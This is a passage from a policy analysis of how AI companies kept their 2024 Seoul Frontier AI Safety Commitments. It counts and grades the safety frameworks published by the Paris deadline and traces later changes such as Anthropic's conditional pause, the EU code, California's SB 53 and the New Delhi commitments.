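About half of them did. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, and four more made the same promise just before it opened. A safety framework explains how a company will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do if those risks grow too high. Ten or eleven of the 20 companies had probably published one by the time the summit opened on 10 February 2025. The total reached twelve in March and was still twelve in December.

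### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The companies promised to build and release their frontier models responsibly, and to show this by publishing a framework on severe risks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". They also made more detailed promises in eight paragraphs, grouped under three intended outcomes.

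| Outcome | Paragraph | What each company promised |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks effectively | I | Assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| | II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk |
| | III | Explain which safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds |
| | IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold |
| | V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this |
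| Be accountable | VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources |
| Be transparent | VII | Tell the public how it is carrying out paragraphs I to VI, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive details |
| | VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its framework, "if at all" |

Paragraphs II and IV matter most. Under paragraph II, each company has to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. A threshold might be an ability, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, or an estimate of the risk. It should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. The companies also agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples, and take advice from trusted outsiders such as their home governments.

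Paragraph IV allows a company to go on developing and releasing a model only if it judges that the remaining risk, after safeguards, would stay below the threshold. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't reduce the risk that far. OpenAI already had a rule of this kind, which is quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit research group that studies dangerous abilities in AI models. OpenAI graded each model's risks as low, medium, high or critical. It would release a model only if the grade after safeguards was medium or below, and would develop it further only if the grade was high or below. Bengio calls such rules "if-then commitments".

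Because the science was still developing, the commitments let companies change their approach to any of the eight paragraphs if they publicly explained why. This is sensible for testing methods, which were bound to improve. But it also covers the promise to stop, so a company can arguably weaken that promise and stay within the commitments by publishing an explanation. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, have since found that four leading companies weakened or dropped their promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

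Nobody had the job of collecting the frameworks, checking them against the eight paragraphs or announcing which companies were late. A company could satisfy paragraph VIII by explaining that no outsiders take part. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight paragraphs. Researchers didn't try to track the communiqué of the first nuclear security summit because it contained phrases like that.

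In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it. Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether each company was doing enough. That was a reasonable hope, but it depended on people volunteering to check.

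### Who signed

The 16 original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), xAI and Zhipu.ai. They included companies from the United States, Europe, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates, a broader group than had made the earlier American promises.

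On Friday 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, Britain added four companies to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024). They were the American chip designer Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). Magic had already published a policy in July 2024. The other three had committed to publishing one by the summit, but none did.

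The late additions brought the number of Chinese signatories from one to three, which was valuable because the promises would otherwise look mostly Western. But adding companies with no framework three days before the deadline made it certain that some signatories would miss it.

The commitments apply only to frontier models. Several signatories, such as Samsung and Cohere, weren't building models at that level and could argue that they had little to put in a framework, but the promise to publish doesn't exempt them.

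### Preparing for the deadline

Britain did most of the visible work to get companies to meet the deadline, even though France was the next host. In September 2024 the UK government announced a conference in the San Francisco area on 21 and 22 November, overlapping with the first meeting of the Network of government institutes (*UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*, 2024). The British institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI organised it. Before the Seoul summit, Garfinkel and colleagues had recommended that companies revise and share their safety policies at every summit, so the conference continued a plan he had helped to devise.

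The UK AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024) described the conference as a "Road to France" event. The institute asked for submissions in advance and arranged the topics by paragraph of the commitments. Companies could present a draft framework and get comments on it. One suggested topic was who should set thresholds and why, so that question was still unsettled six months after the companies had promised to set them. Another was what help companies needed if they hadn't yet built a frontier system or written a framework, which suggests the organisers expected some signatories to struggle.

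The event was mainly for the signatories' own staff who were working on the frameworks, according to the UK government's *Response* (2024) to a freedom-of-information request. Companies had to pay their own way. In a second *Response* (2024), officials said places were limited to 90 and named more than 40 other organisations with ties to the event, including RAND, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The list includes no French ministry or research institute, although it may not cover everyone who attended.

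The conference was useful to companies writing their first framework because it came eleven weeks before the summit, when they could already have a draft and still have time to change it. It also put the people writing these documents in touch with each other. The institute also published practical guidance. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, summarised current thinking on what a framework should contain under three headings: identifying and assessing risks, reducing them, and governance.

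Some companies reported on their progress just before the summit. On 7 February OpenAI (2025) posted an update on its voluntary commitments. OpenAI relied on the Preparedness Framework it had published after the Bletchley summit and promised a revised version later in the year. It also listed the system cards, or safety reports, it had released for five models since Seoul, and noted that the American and British institutes had tested two of its models. The post also describes OpenAI as a signatory of the Bletchley Declaration, which only governments signed.

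Also on 7 February, the OECD launched an online tool where companies could report on how they follow the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. The Seoul commitments had no comparable tool. Each company put its framework on its own website, and anyone who wanted to compare the frameworks had to find each one separately.

### How many met the deadline

The best counts of published frameworks come from METR, which introduced the idea of these policies in 2023 and so is not a neutral observer. But it is easy to check whether a company has published a document, and METR says that listing a framework doesn't mean endorsing it.

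In September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit, only four companies had published a framework, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Three were signatories, and the fourth, Magic, hadn't signed yet. A copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* from mid-March 2025 lists 11 companies. By the end of that month METR had added Nvidia, bringing its count to 12.

| Status | Companies |
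|---|---|
| Published by September 2024 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, OpenAI |
| On METR's list by mid-March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |
| Added later in March 2025 | Nvidia |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, TII, Zhipu.ai |

IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document was about AI that runs on its devices. METR leaves both out of its total, as does *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In November 2025, that paper counted eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, as having failed to honour their commitment. In December, METR's list still had the same 12 companies, as did the new edition of its comparison.

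None of these counts is from the day the summit opened. The number that day can't have been much higher than 11, and may have been 10. The xAI draft that METR links to has 20 February in its file name, ten days after the deadline, though it may have replaced an earlier version. Amazon only just met the deadline, judging by a file name that seems to date its final text to 9 February.

On the first test of continuity, whether the promised work arrived on time, the AI companies did much worse than the countries at the first nuclear security summit. Shortly before the second summit, those countries had carried out about 80 percent of their pledges. But each country had chosen its own pledges, while the AI companies all signed the same text, so some promised more than they were ready to do.

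The deadline seems to have worked on companies that were close to ready. The number of published frameworks nearly tripled between September 2024 and mid-March 2025, and at least three of the new ones are dated February. Companies can write frameworks without a summit, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2023, but so many finishing in the same few weeks is unlikely to be a coincidence. The total didn't change for the rest of the year after March, and the companies that had published nothing had no later deadline to meet.

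The Seoul press release includes a statement attributed to Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, that looks forward to discussing "our safety framework" in Paris, but Inflection still had no framework by December 2025. The Chinese signatories may have had less reason to publish one, since Wilhelm (2025), in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, points out that China has its own AI Safety Commitments with similar content. But MiniMax and 01.AI chose to join the international version anyway.

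### What the frameworks contained

Counting the frameworks treats a detailed set of rules the same as a few pages of good intentions. In its March 2025 comparison, METR looked for nine elements it had found in the earliest frameworks. They include thresholds, security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), safeguards on release, and conditions for stopping. METR's list overlaps heavily with the commitments but isn't identical to them.

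| Company | Elements present, out of nine | Thresholds | Conditions for stopping release | Conditions for stopping development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI | 9 | yes | yes | yes |
| Meta | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| Amazon | 8 | yes | yes | no |
| Magic | 7 | yes | no | yes |
| Naver | 5 | no | yes | no |
| xAI (draft) | 5 | yes | no | no |
| Cohere | 3 | no | no | no |
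| Nvidia | 3 | no | no | no |

Only six of the 20 signatories therefore had a framework with conditions for stopping both release and development, as paragraph IV calls for. Three of those six, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had a framework by the month of the Seoul summit, so the Paris deadline doesn't explain theirs. The Microsoft and G42 frameworks are better evidence that the deadline led to substantial frameworks, and so is Meta's, though it lacks one element.

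METR recorded only whether each element was present, which is a fairly low bar. xAI's draft counts as having thresholds, but xAI said only that they "could be used" for a test it intended to run. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it couldn't reduce the risk, but it would protect such a model from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", and almost any decision could be justified as a matter of commercial practicability. Google DeepMind warned that it might not adopt its own measures unless other developers adopted similar ones. That is a fair worry for a company facing competitors, but the Seoul commitments contain no such condition.

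Nvidia's approach addresses severe risk without any rule for stopping. It scores each model from one to five, and a model with the highest score needs a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee, such as Nvidia's own ethics committee. The committee could presumably refuse, but Nvidia didn't say when it must.

### Anthropic and Cohere compared

The published frameworks varied in how much they covered. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in March 2025, had all nine of METR's elements, while the framework from Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, had three.

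| Paragraph | Anthropic | Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Rules on when to test, and on bringing out a model's full abilities | Covers risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs, without either rule |
| II. Set thresholds | For weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research | None |
| III. Plan safeguards | Stronger security and release safeguards at each threshold | Security for model weights |
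| IV. Stop if necessary | Conditions for stopping release and development | None |
| V. Keep improving | Process for updating the policy | Process for updating the framework |
| VI and VIII. Accountability and outsiders | Some oversight | Some oversight |
| VII. Be transparent | Framework and results of safety tests | Framework |

The row on thresholds is the most important. Anthropic sets one threshold at the ability to "significantly" help people with only a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It assesses this by comparing what such people could achieve with the model and with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. A higher threshold covers substantial help for a state weapons programme. The lower threshold still depends on what counts as "significantly" helping, but an outsider could in principle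 run the comparison and dispute Anthropic's result.

Cohere published its framework on time but left out the two most important parts of its promise, thresholds for severe risks and a willingness to stop. The framework focuses instead on harms to Cohere's business customers, such as insecure computer code, and on malicious uses such as child sexual exploitation. These harms are serious, and Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, was open about his priorities when he signed. In the Seoul press release, he stressed disinformation, data security and bias, and called for effort to go to the risks most likely to cause problems.

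Cohere's best defence is that its models are not at the frontier, so it had no dangerous abilities to set thresholds for. This has some merit, but paragraph II would then have been easy to satisfy, because a company that is sure its models will never help anyone build a weapon gives up nothing by promising to stop if they do.

### Grading the companies

Several outside groups went further than METR and graded the companies. The Midas Project, an American watchdog that campaigns on the conduct of AI companies, launched its Seoul Commitment Tracker after the deadline to grade the 16 original signatories specifically on the Seoul promises. The letter grades covered the quality of each company's written policy and, where there was evidence, how the company had carried it out. The tracker's creator called the grades one opinionated take and asked people not to take them too seriously.

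In results announced on 19 February, The Midas Project (2025) gave Anthropic the top grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F. Ten of the 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly met every part of the commitment. The group found thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies, but credited some for addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive AI.

By the same count, six companies had publicly met every part of the commitment, but none of them got better than a B-. The grades therefore measure how good the Midas Project thought a policy was, as well as whether the company had kept its promise, and a company could reasonably object that it hadn't promised a policy that would earn a high grade.

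The Fs are easier to trust because six of the original signatories had no framework on METR's list, and these are probably the six that received Fs, although the press release doesn't name them. If so, xAI had not received an F on 19 February, which suggests that some version of its draft was already public. Assessing a published framework takes judgement. METR found eight of its nine elements in Meta's framework, but the Midas Project counted Meta among the companies that fell short.

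A campaigning group has an interest in giving low marks, because "companies broke their promises" gets more attention than "companies mostly published". That doesn't make the marks wrong, but the evidence behind each one matters more than the letter grade. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) present their evidence much more openly in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work at SaferAI, which also wants stricter risk management, and they scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. For each of the 780 scores, they quote the framework, explain their reasoning and suggest an improvement, so a company can dispute any score.

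Anthropic scored highest here too, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8. The median was 18 percent. The grading is harsh, partly because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have had decades to develop their methods. The criteria also come largely from a framework that SaferAI's own researchers had proposed. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that adopted all the best practices already in the 12 frameworks would score 54 percent, so the state of the science doesn't explain the gap between 18 and 54.

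The study came out ten months after the Paris summit and covers frameworks that several companies had revised by then, so it doesn't show what they had delivered by the deadline. It also helps explain why outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has kept its word. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and most used phrases like "may consider" about big decisions such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues also list as a limitation that published documents don't show whether a company follows its framework.

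Despite their faults, the outside assessments were the closest thing to an official check. ITU mentions the Seoul Commitment Tracker in its 2025 report on AI governance, presumably because no government had published a count. The forum post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, an early reaction to the Seoul announcement, argued that people mainly noticed which companies had such documents and paid almost no attention to what they contained or whether companies followed them. The tracker and the SaferAI study were attempts to change that.

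### What France did with the frameworks

The French hosts did very little with the companies' commitments. The AI Action Summit's statement referred to the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits in part of one sentence. *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, put the statement's length at 799 words. The signatories did not mention that the companies' deadline had arrived, ask for the missing frameworks or set a new date for them.

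Companies presented their frameworks in Paris, but away from the summit. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that participating organisations hastily arranged the presentations in hotels around the city. He had hoped for a summit in the spirit of Bletchley Park and was plainly disappointed, so his account may be harsher than a French official's would be. But RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* also contrasts the side events with the main hall, though it is more positive about the side events, where researchers showed real progress on managing AI risks. According to CSIS, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

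The change of theme is probably enough to explain why the summit didn't ask each signatory for its framework on the main stage. The hosts also had little to gain from asking. The French government wanted the summit to attract investment, and Mistral, the best-known French AI company, was among those that had published nothing, so the question would have embarrassed the hosts. There is no evidence that this was the reason.

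The frameworks therefore did very badly on the second test, whether the next host recognised the work, though the host did not reject the promise. The expectation that someone in Paris would look was enough to get some companies to publish in the final days. Mistral and Inflection missed the date and got a bad grade from a watchdog, but faced no consequences from the summit.

### Who owned the frameworks

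The frameworks easily pass the third test, which is whether someone other than the host owns the work and pays for it. Each company wrote its own at its own expense, and France couldn't cancel them or cut their budget. OpenAI's plan to publish a revised version later in 2025 didn't depend on what happened in Paris. In this sense the frameworks are safer than the International AI Safety Report, which relies heavily on British money.

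But each framework belongs to the company that promised it. If Britain stopped paying for the safety report, other governments could at least try to take it over. A change of summit host doesn't threaten the frameworks, but nobody can take one over if its company loses interest. The company can let it go out of date or, as the commitments allow, rewrite it and give reasons.

Britain organised the November conference and kept the list of signatories, and it was still adding names nearly nine months after it had stopped being a host. Its technology ministry did not reply when MLex asked about the additions. The only list of which signatories had published their frameworks came from METR, which had no official role in the summits.

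## What followed the company commitments after the Paris deadline?

Of the promises AI companies made in Seoul, only the one to publish a safety framework had a deadline, the Paris summit. The others, including the promise to stop if a risk stayed too high, still applied after the summit closed on 11 February 2025, but no deadlines remained.

A later host could have fixed this by asking governments to agree on a new date. Neither France nor India did.

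### Two summits without a renewal

The Paris statement only noted the earlier commitments, and the New Delhi declaration mentions no earlier summit. The closest governments came to mentioning the commitments in New Delhi was a line quoted by GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, in which they "recognise the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. That line could cover the Seoul commitments, which are industry-led, but it could also cover any company's code of conduct, since it names no company, document or date.

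US opposition may not be the reason for the omission, and a simpler explanation is that India cared more about other things. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes the summits as moving from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park to AI's real-world impact in New Delhi. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that the US "totally" rejects global governance of AI. But Brookings, another think tank, points out that the US still endorsed a declaration full of "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, which might show some openness to cooperation of that kind. If so, the US could probably have accepted a renewal of the Seoul promises, which were also voluntary.

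### The frameworks at the end of 2025

Without a new deadline, no other company published a framework between March and December 2025, and none withdrew one. The existing 12 frameworks changed only slightly, judging by the comparisons METR made in those two months.

| Element | Frameworks with it, March 2025 | Frameworks with it, December 2025 | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 9 | 9 | – |
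| Conditions for stopping release | 8 | 9 | xAI |
| Conditions for stopping development | 7 | 8 | Nvidia |
| Both conditions for stopping | 6 | 6 | – |

The last row matters most because paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments covers both release and development. The same six companies had conditions for both at the start and end of the period.

Even the small gains may be overstated. METR's index marks only the Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI frameworks as updated since publication. Nvidia's is not among them, so METR may have read the same document differently the second time. xAI did replace its draft, but the final version describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", which is hardly firmer than the draft's "could be used".

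Before the update, OpenAI's rule was to release a model only if it graded the remaining risk as medium or below. Now it can release a model that reaches the "High" threshold once it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Both rules depend on OpenAI's own judgement, but the old one produced a grade that outsiders could see.

OpenAI also dropped persuasion, one of the four risks in its original framework, and now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation the same year. Both changes are consistent with the Seoul text, which let each company choose which risks to cover.

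The companies also measure the same danger in different ways. For biological weapons, OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic uses 2023 as its baseline. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Taken literally, that word excludes any dangerous ability that a rival's model also offers, so Meta's threshold could rise each time another company releases a risky model. A summit that reviewed the frameworks could have asked the companies to agree on one baseline.

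### Anthropic drops its unconditional pledge to pause

The most important change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a full rewrite, took effect. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It no longer promises to pause if it doesn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

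Under paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, Anthropic shouldn't develop or deploy a model that crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic's new policy allows the company to continue if a rival is close behind. Paragraph IV has no exception for competition, so in this case the policy falls short of what Anthropic promised.

But Anthropic made the change publicly, so it can argue that the Seoul clause on explaining changes covers it. If that argument is right, paragraph IV binds a company only until the company decides to do something else and announces it.

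A serious argument for the exception is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one and leave the world no safer. Tobey thought the nuclear summits had largely avoided this competitive problem. The argument against the exception is that a threshold marks a risk the company itself has called intolerable, and a rival's progress doesn't make that risk any smaller. Every leading company can also cite the others as a reason not to stop, so the exception would apply most often when several companies are level, which is also when a pause would be most useful.

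A checklist probably wouldn't show the change, because Anthropic still has conditions under which it would pause, and METR could reasonably keep counting them as present.

Anthropic's new policy took effect four days after the New Delhi summit closed and sixteen months before the next one. There is no evidence that the company chose the date because of the summits, but no meeting was coming up soon at which a host might ask about the change.

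### From promise to law

By the time Anthropic rewrote its policy, the EU and California had both adopted rules that resemble the Seoul commitments, so publishing a framework was no longer purely voluntary.

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is optional, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones on the European market.

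California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | voluntary | optional to sign, backed by the AI Act | binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
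| Thresholds | set by the company, and possible to assess | measurable tiers of risk, including one the model hasn't reached | the company describes how it defines and assesses them |
| Who sees the framework | the public | the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed | the public, on the company's website |
| When to stop | don't develop or deploy if risk can't stay below the threshold | go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | no rule |
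| Changing the framework | explain publicly | record what changed and why | publish the new version and a justification within 30 days |

The EU's rule on tiers is stricter than paragraph II of the Seoul commitments in one way. A company must define at least one level of risk that its model has not yet reached, as METR's quotation from the code shows. The company therefore cannot write thresholds only for dangers it has already dealt with, and it has to do some planning for its next model.

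California's most important addition is the requirement that companies comply with their own frameworks. METR quotes the law as saying that a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. A company that ignored its published framework risked only bad publicity under the Seoul commitments, but in California it would be breaking the law. Anthropic rewrote its framework eight weeks after the law took effect, so it was legally required to justify the change, which had been voluntary under the Seoul text.

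The California law doesn't require a company to stop, however. The company must describe how it weighs its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and then follow that description. It can therefore comply without ever promising to pause.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Like California, New York focuses on the largest developers.

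### Did lawmakers take over the promise, or did the summits lose it?

The optimistic view is that the commitments ended well because companies got used to writing frameworks and lawmakers then made the practice compulsory. California's legislators reasoned similarly in the findings of their act, noting that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A legal duty also doesn't expire when a summit ends, and it has reached at least one company that missed the Paris deadline, since Mistral signed the EU code in 2025. On this view, the summits could stop pursuing the commitments because institutions with more authority had taken them over.

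The first company safety frameworks predate the Seoul summit, so legislators could have copied the idea without it. The Paris deadline probably helped them by producing more examples, which made it easier to call the practice normal.

The EU code and the two American laws also miss some companies. Meta, which has a framework, refused to sign the EU code. California's revenue threshold probably excludes most of the companies that published nothing, and none of the three binds a Chinese developer that does no business where they apply. The Seoul list was short, but it included companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

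The stronger case against the optimistic view is that the summits no longer have any part in deciding companies' obligations. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, all signatories of the Seoul commitments, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to put their own safety controls in place and have them reviewed internally and by independent outsiders, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) adds that boards of directors will have oversight and that the White House is considering making the accord binding.

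Independent review was among the weakest parts of the Seoul text, so the accord is an obvious next step. Governments could have asked for it at the Paris or New Delhi summit. Instead, one government obtained it from six American companies, and no other country has a role in following it up.

Lawmakers have therefore adopted mainly the promise to publish, which was easy to check, and California's requirement is stronger than what the companies promised in Seoul. The promise to stop has held up much less well. The EU code contains a version of it, but California left it out and Anthropic has made its own conditional.

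### The New Delhi commitments

On 19 February 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They contain two voluntary promises, which differ from the companies' earlier commitments.

The first is about how people use AI. Companies will publish "statistical insights" drawn from usage data that they have anonymised, combined and sorted into categories. A company might, for example, remove names from its chat records, classify each conversation by the kind of work involved, and report the totals by country. The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026) gives the due date as "by the next AI Summit", as does Mint's *AI Summit* (2026). The next summit is in Geneva in June 2027.

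The ministry wants the figures as evidence on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The request is sensible because AI companies know far more than governments about who uses their products and for what, and a labour ministry can't easily collect the information itself.

The second promise is to test AI systems in more languages and cultural settings, especially those of poorer countries. Companies will choose which languages, tests and systems to cover, and will work with local organisations on languages that existing tests neglect. The Network's joint tests support working with local organisations, because automated judges struggled with some of these languages. The reported text includes no deadline.

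| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | New Delhi commitments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies must publish | a framework for severe risks | statistics on how people use AI |
| Due at | Paris | Geneva |
| Time allowed | just under 9 months | 16 months |
| Other main promises | thresholds, safeguards, stopping if necessary | tests in more languages and cultures |
| Signatories | 16, later 20 | 11 named |

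The list of signatories is less certain than it was in Seoul. The Indian Express names nine companies "among others". The longest list, from the consultancy The Asia Group (2026), has 11: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. The total may be 13.

All seven foreign companies had signed in Seoul and published a safety framework by the end of 2025. None of the six Seoul signatories without a framework is on the list. Mistral's chief executive gave a keynote speech in New Delhi, but neither list includes his company. The companies most willing to make a new promise seem to be those that at least published something after the last one. That makes on-time delivery in Geneva more likely, but it also means the commitments aren't reaching the companies that need the most pressure.

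#### Easy promises

The New Delhi promises are much less demanding than the Seoul ones. None of them could require a company to hold back a product, and some companies were already doing what they promised. Anthropic had published regular statistics on how people use its models since February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use that September. The Asia Group's account of the summit also mentions Anthropic's evaluations with three Indian partners, and new models from Sarvam for 22 Indian languages and from Cohere for more than 70 languages.

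Easy promises can still be useful if they produce comparable results. Mint reports that the usage statistics should become a baseline for tracking how AI spreads across regions over time. For that, the companies would need to sort conversations into the same categories and report on the same countries, but the reported parts of the text require neither. If Google counts by industry and Microsoft by occupation, ministers in Geneva won't be able to use the two reports as a common baseline. The second promise has the same problem because companies can choose which languages and tests to use.

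Reactions in New Delhi were mixed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it a good sign that there were any commitments and hoped they would lead to binding agreements (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors more urgently than ever, but that none of this reached the official outcome.

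Both have a point, but Russell's hope seems less realistic. The Seoul commitments led towards law partly because a legislator could take a framework with thresholds and require companies to follow it. Usage statistics could inform laws about jobs or training, but they contain no rule for a company to follow.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Unlike the Seoul promises, the New Delhi promises may have an office that collects the results. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress "through established transparency mechanisms, such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework", which the OECD runs. The newspaper accounts that quote the commitments are less specific. Hindustan Times' *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI* (2026) mentions only publishing "directly or through international collaborations". The Hiroshima framework is probably one option, and companies don't appear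 to be required to use it.

The framework is an online tool that the OECD launched just before the Paris summit. The G7 agreed its code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and in 2024, under Italy's, it asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether developers followed the code.

Companies report by filling in an online questionnaire about their practices, which takes about three to four hours according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Under the rules in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, they can save their answers and return to them, and they can submit at any time of the year. The OECD publishes each report on its website alongside the others, and from time to time it analyses them together. The next review will include reports received by 1 September 2026.

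*Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records reports from 19 companies in April 2025, two months after the launch. Only 12 companies had published a safety framework by then. The difference isn't surprising, because describing what a company already does is much easier than setting a limit on what it will do.

Brookings found that the reports' flexible format attracts a wide range of organisations, and that participants benefit internally from preparing them. But the format makes the reports hard to compare, and it isn't clear whom they are for. Brookings also recommends stronger verification of what companies submit. Reports on the New Delhi promises would have the same weaknesses if companies prepared them this way.

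The questionnaire is also a poor fit because the OECD designed it to make measures against risk more transparent and easier to compare, so it has no obvious place for statistics on who uses AI at work. A new version is being piloted, and the OECD could add a section for them. The timing is awkward too, because the cut-off for the next review fell about six months after New Delhi and more than nine months before Geneva. Answers from companies that report later will still be published, but probably not analysed in that review.

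Even so, the arrangement has an advantage over the one in Seoul because the OECD has permanent staff and keeps collecting reports whoever hosts the next summit. But the arrangement belongs to the G7 and the OECD, and India, which launched the commitments, is a member of neither.

As of early October 2026, more than seven months after the announcement, there is no public sign of a joint progress report or of anyone counting which signatories have published. It is too early to call this a failure, because the deadline is more than eight months away and several companies could meet it with work they already do. Many of the Seoul frameworks also came out close to their deadline.

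### A new task for Geneva

The Seoul commitments fail the fourth test of continuity because they set no new task for the summits after Paris. The Paris signatories could have asked the remaining companies to publish their frameworks by the New Delhi summit, or asked those that had already published to agree on common thresholds. Instead, the companies revised their frameworks on their own schedules, and some weakened them.

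The New Delhi commitments pass this test because the companies promised to publish statistics by a named event. Switzerland will inherit a list of companies and can check whether each has published. To ask about safety frameworks as well, it would have to revive a promise that two hosts have let lapse. New York's law may unintentionally offer a better opportunity. It takes effect about six months before the Geneva summit, so by June 2027 the largest developers should have up-to-date frameworks that ministers could compare without requesting new ones.

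## Did ministers meet between summits?

Ministers met between summits once, in Seoul in May 2024. The meeting was first planned as an interim one before France's turn as host, but it now counts as the second summit. There is no public record of ministers holding another meeting of the series between summits. Since then, envoys, officials and think tanks have done the work between summits.

### The plan at Bletchley Park

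Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, announced as she opened the first summit that South Korea would host the next one in six months and France would host another in a year, according to *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023), a Reuters report in The Korea Times.

The Korean government described the Korean event as a "mini summit" by video conference, co-hosted with Britain, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Leads Global AI Norm Discussions... Hosts AI Safety Summit*. It was meant to review what participants had done since Bletchley Park and discuss the agenda for the "second summit", meaning the one in France.

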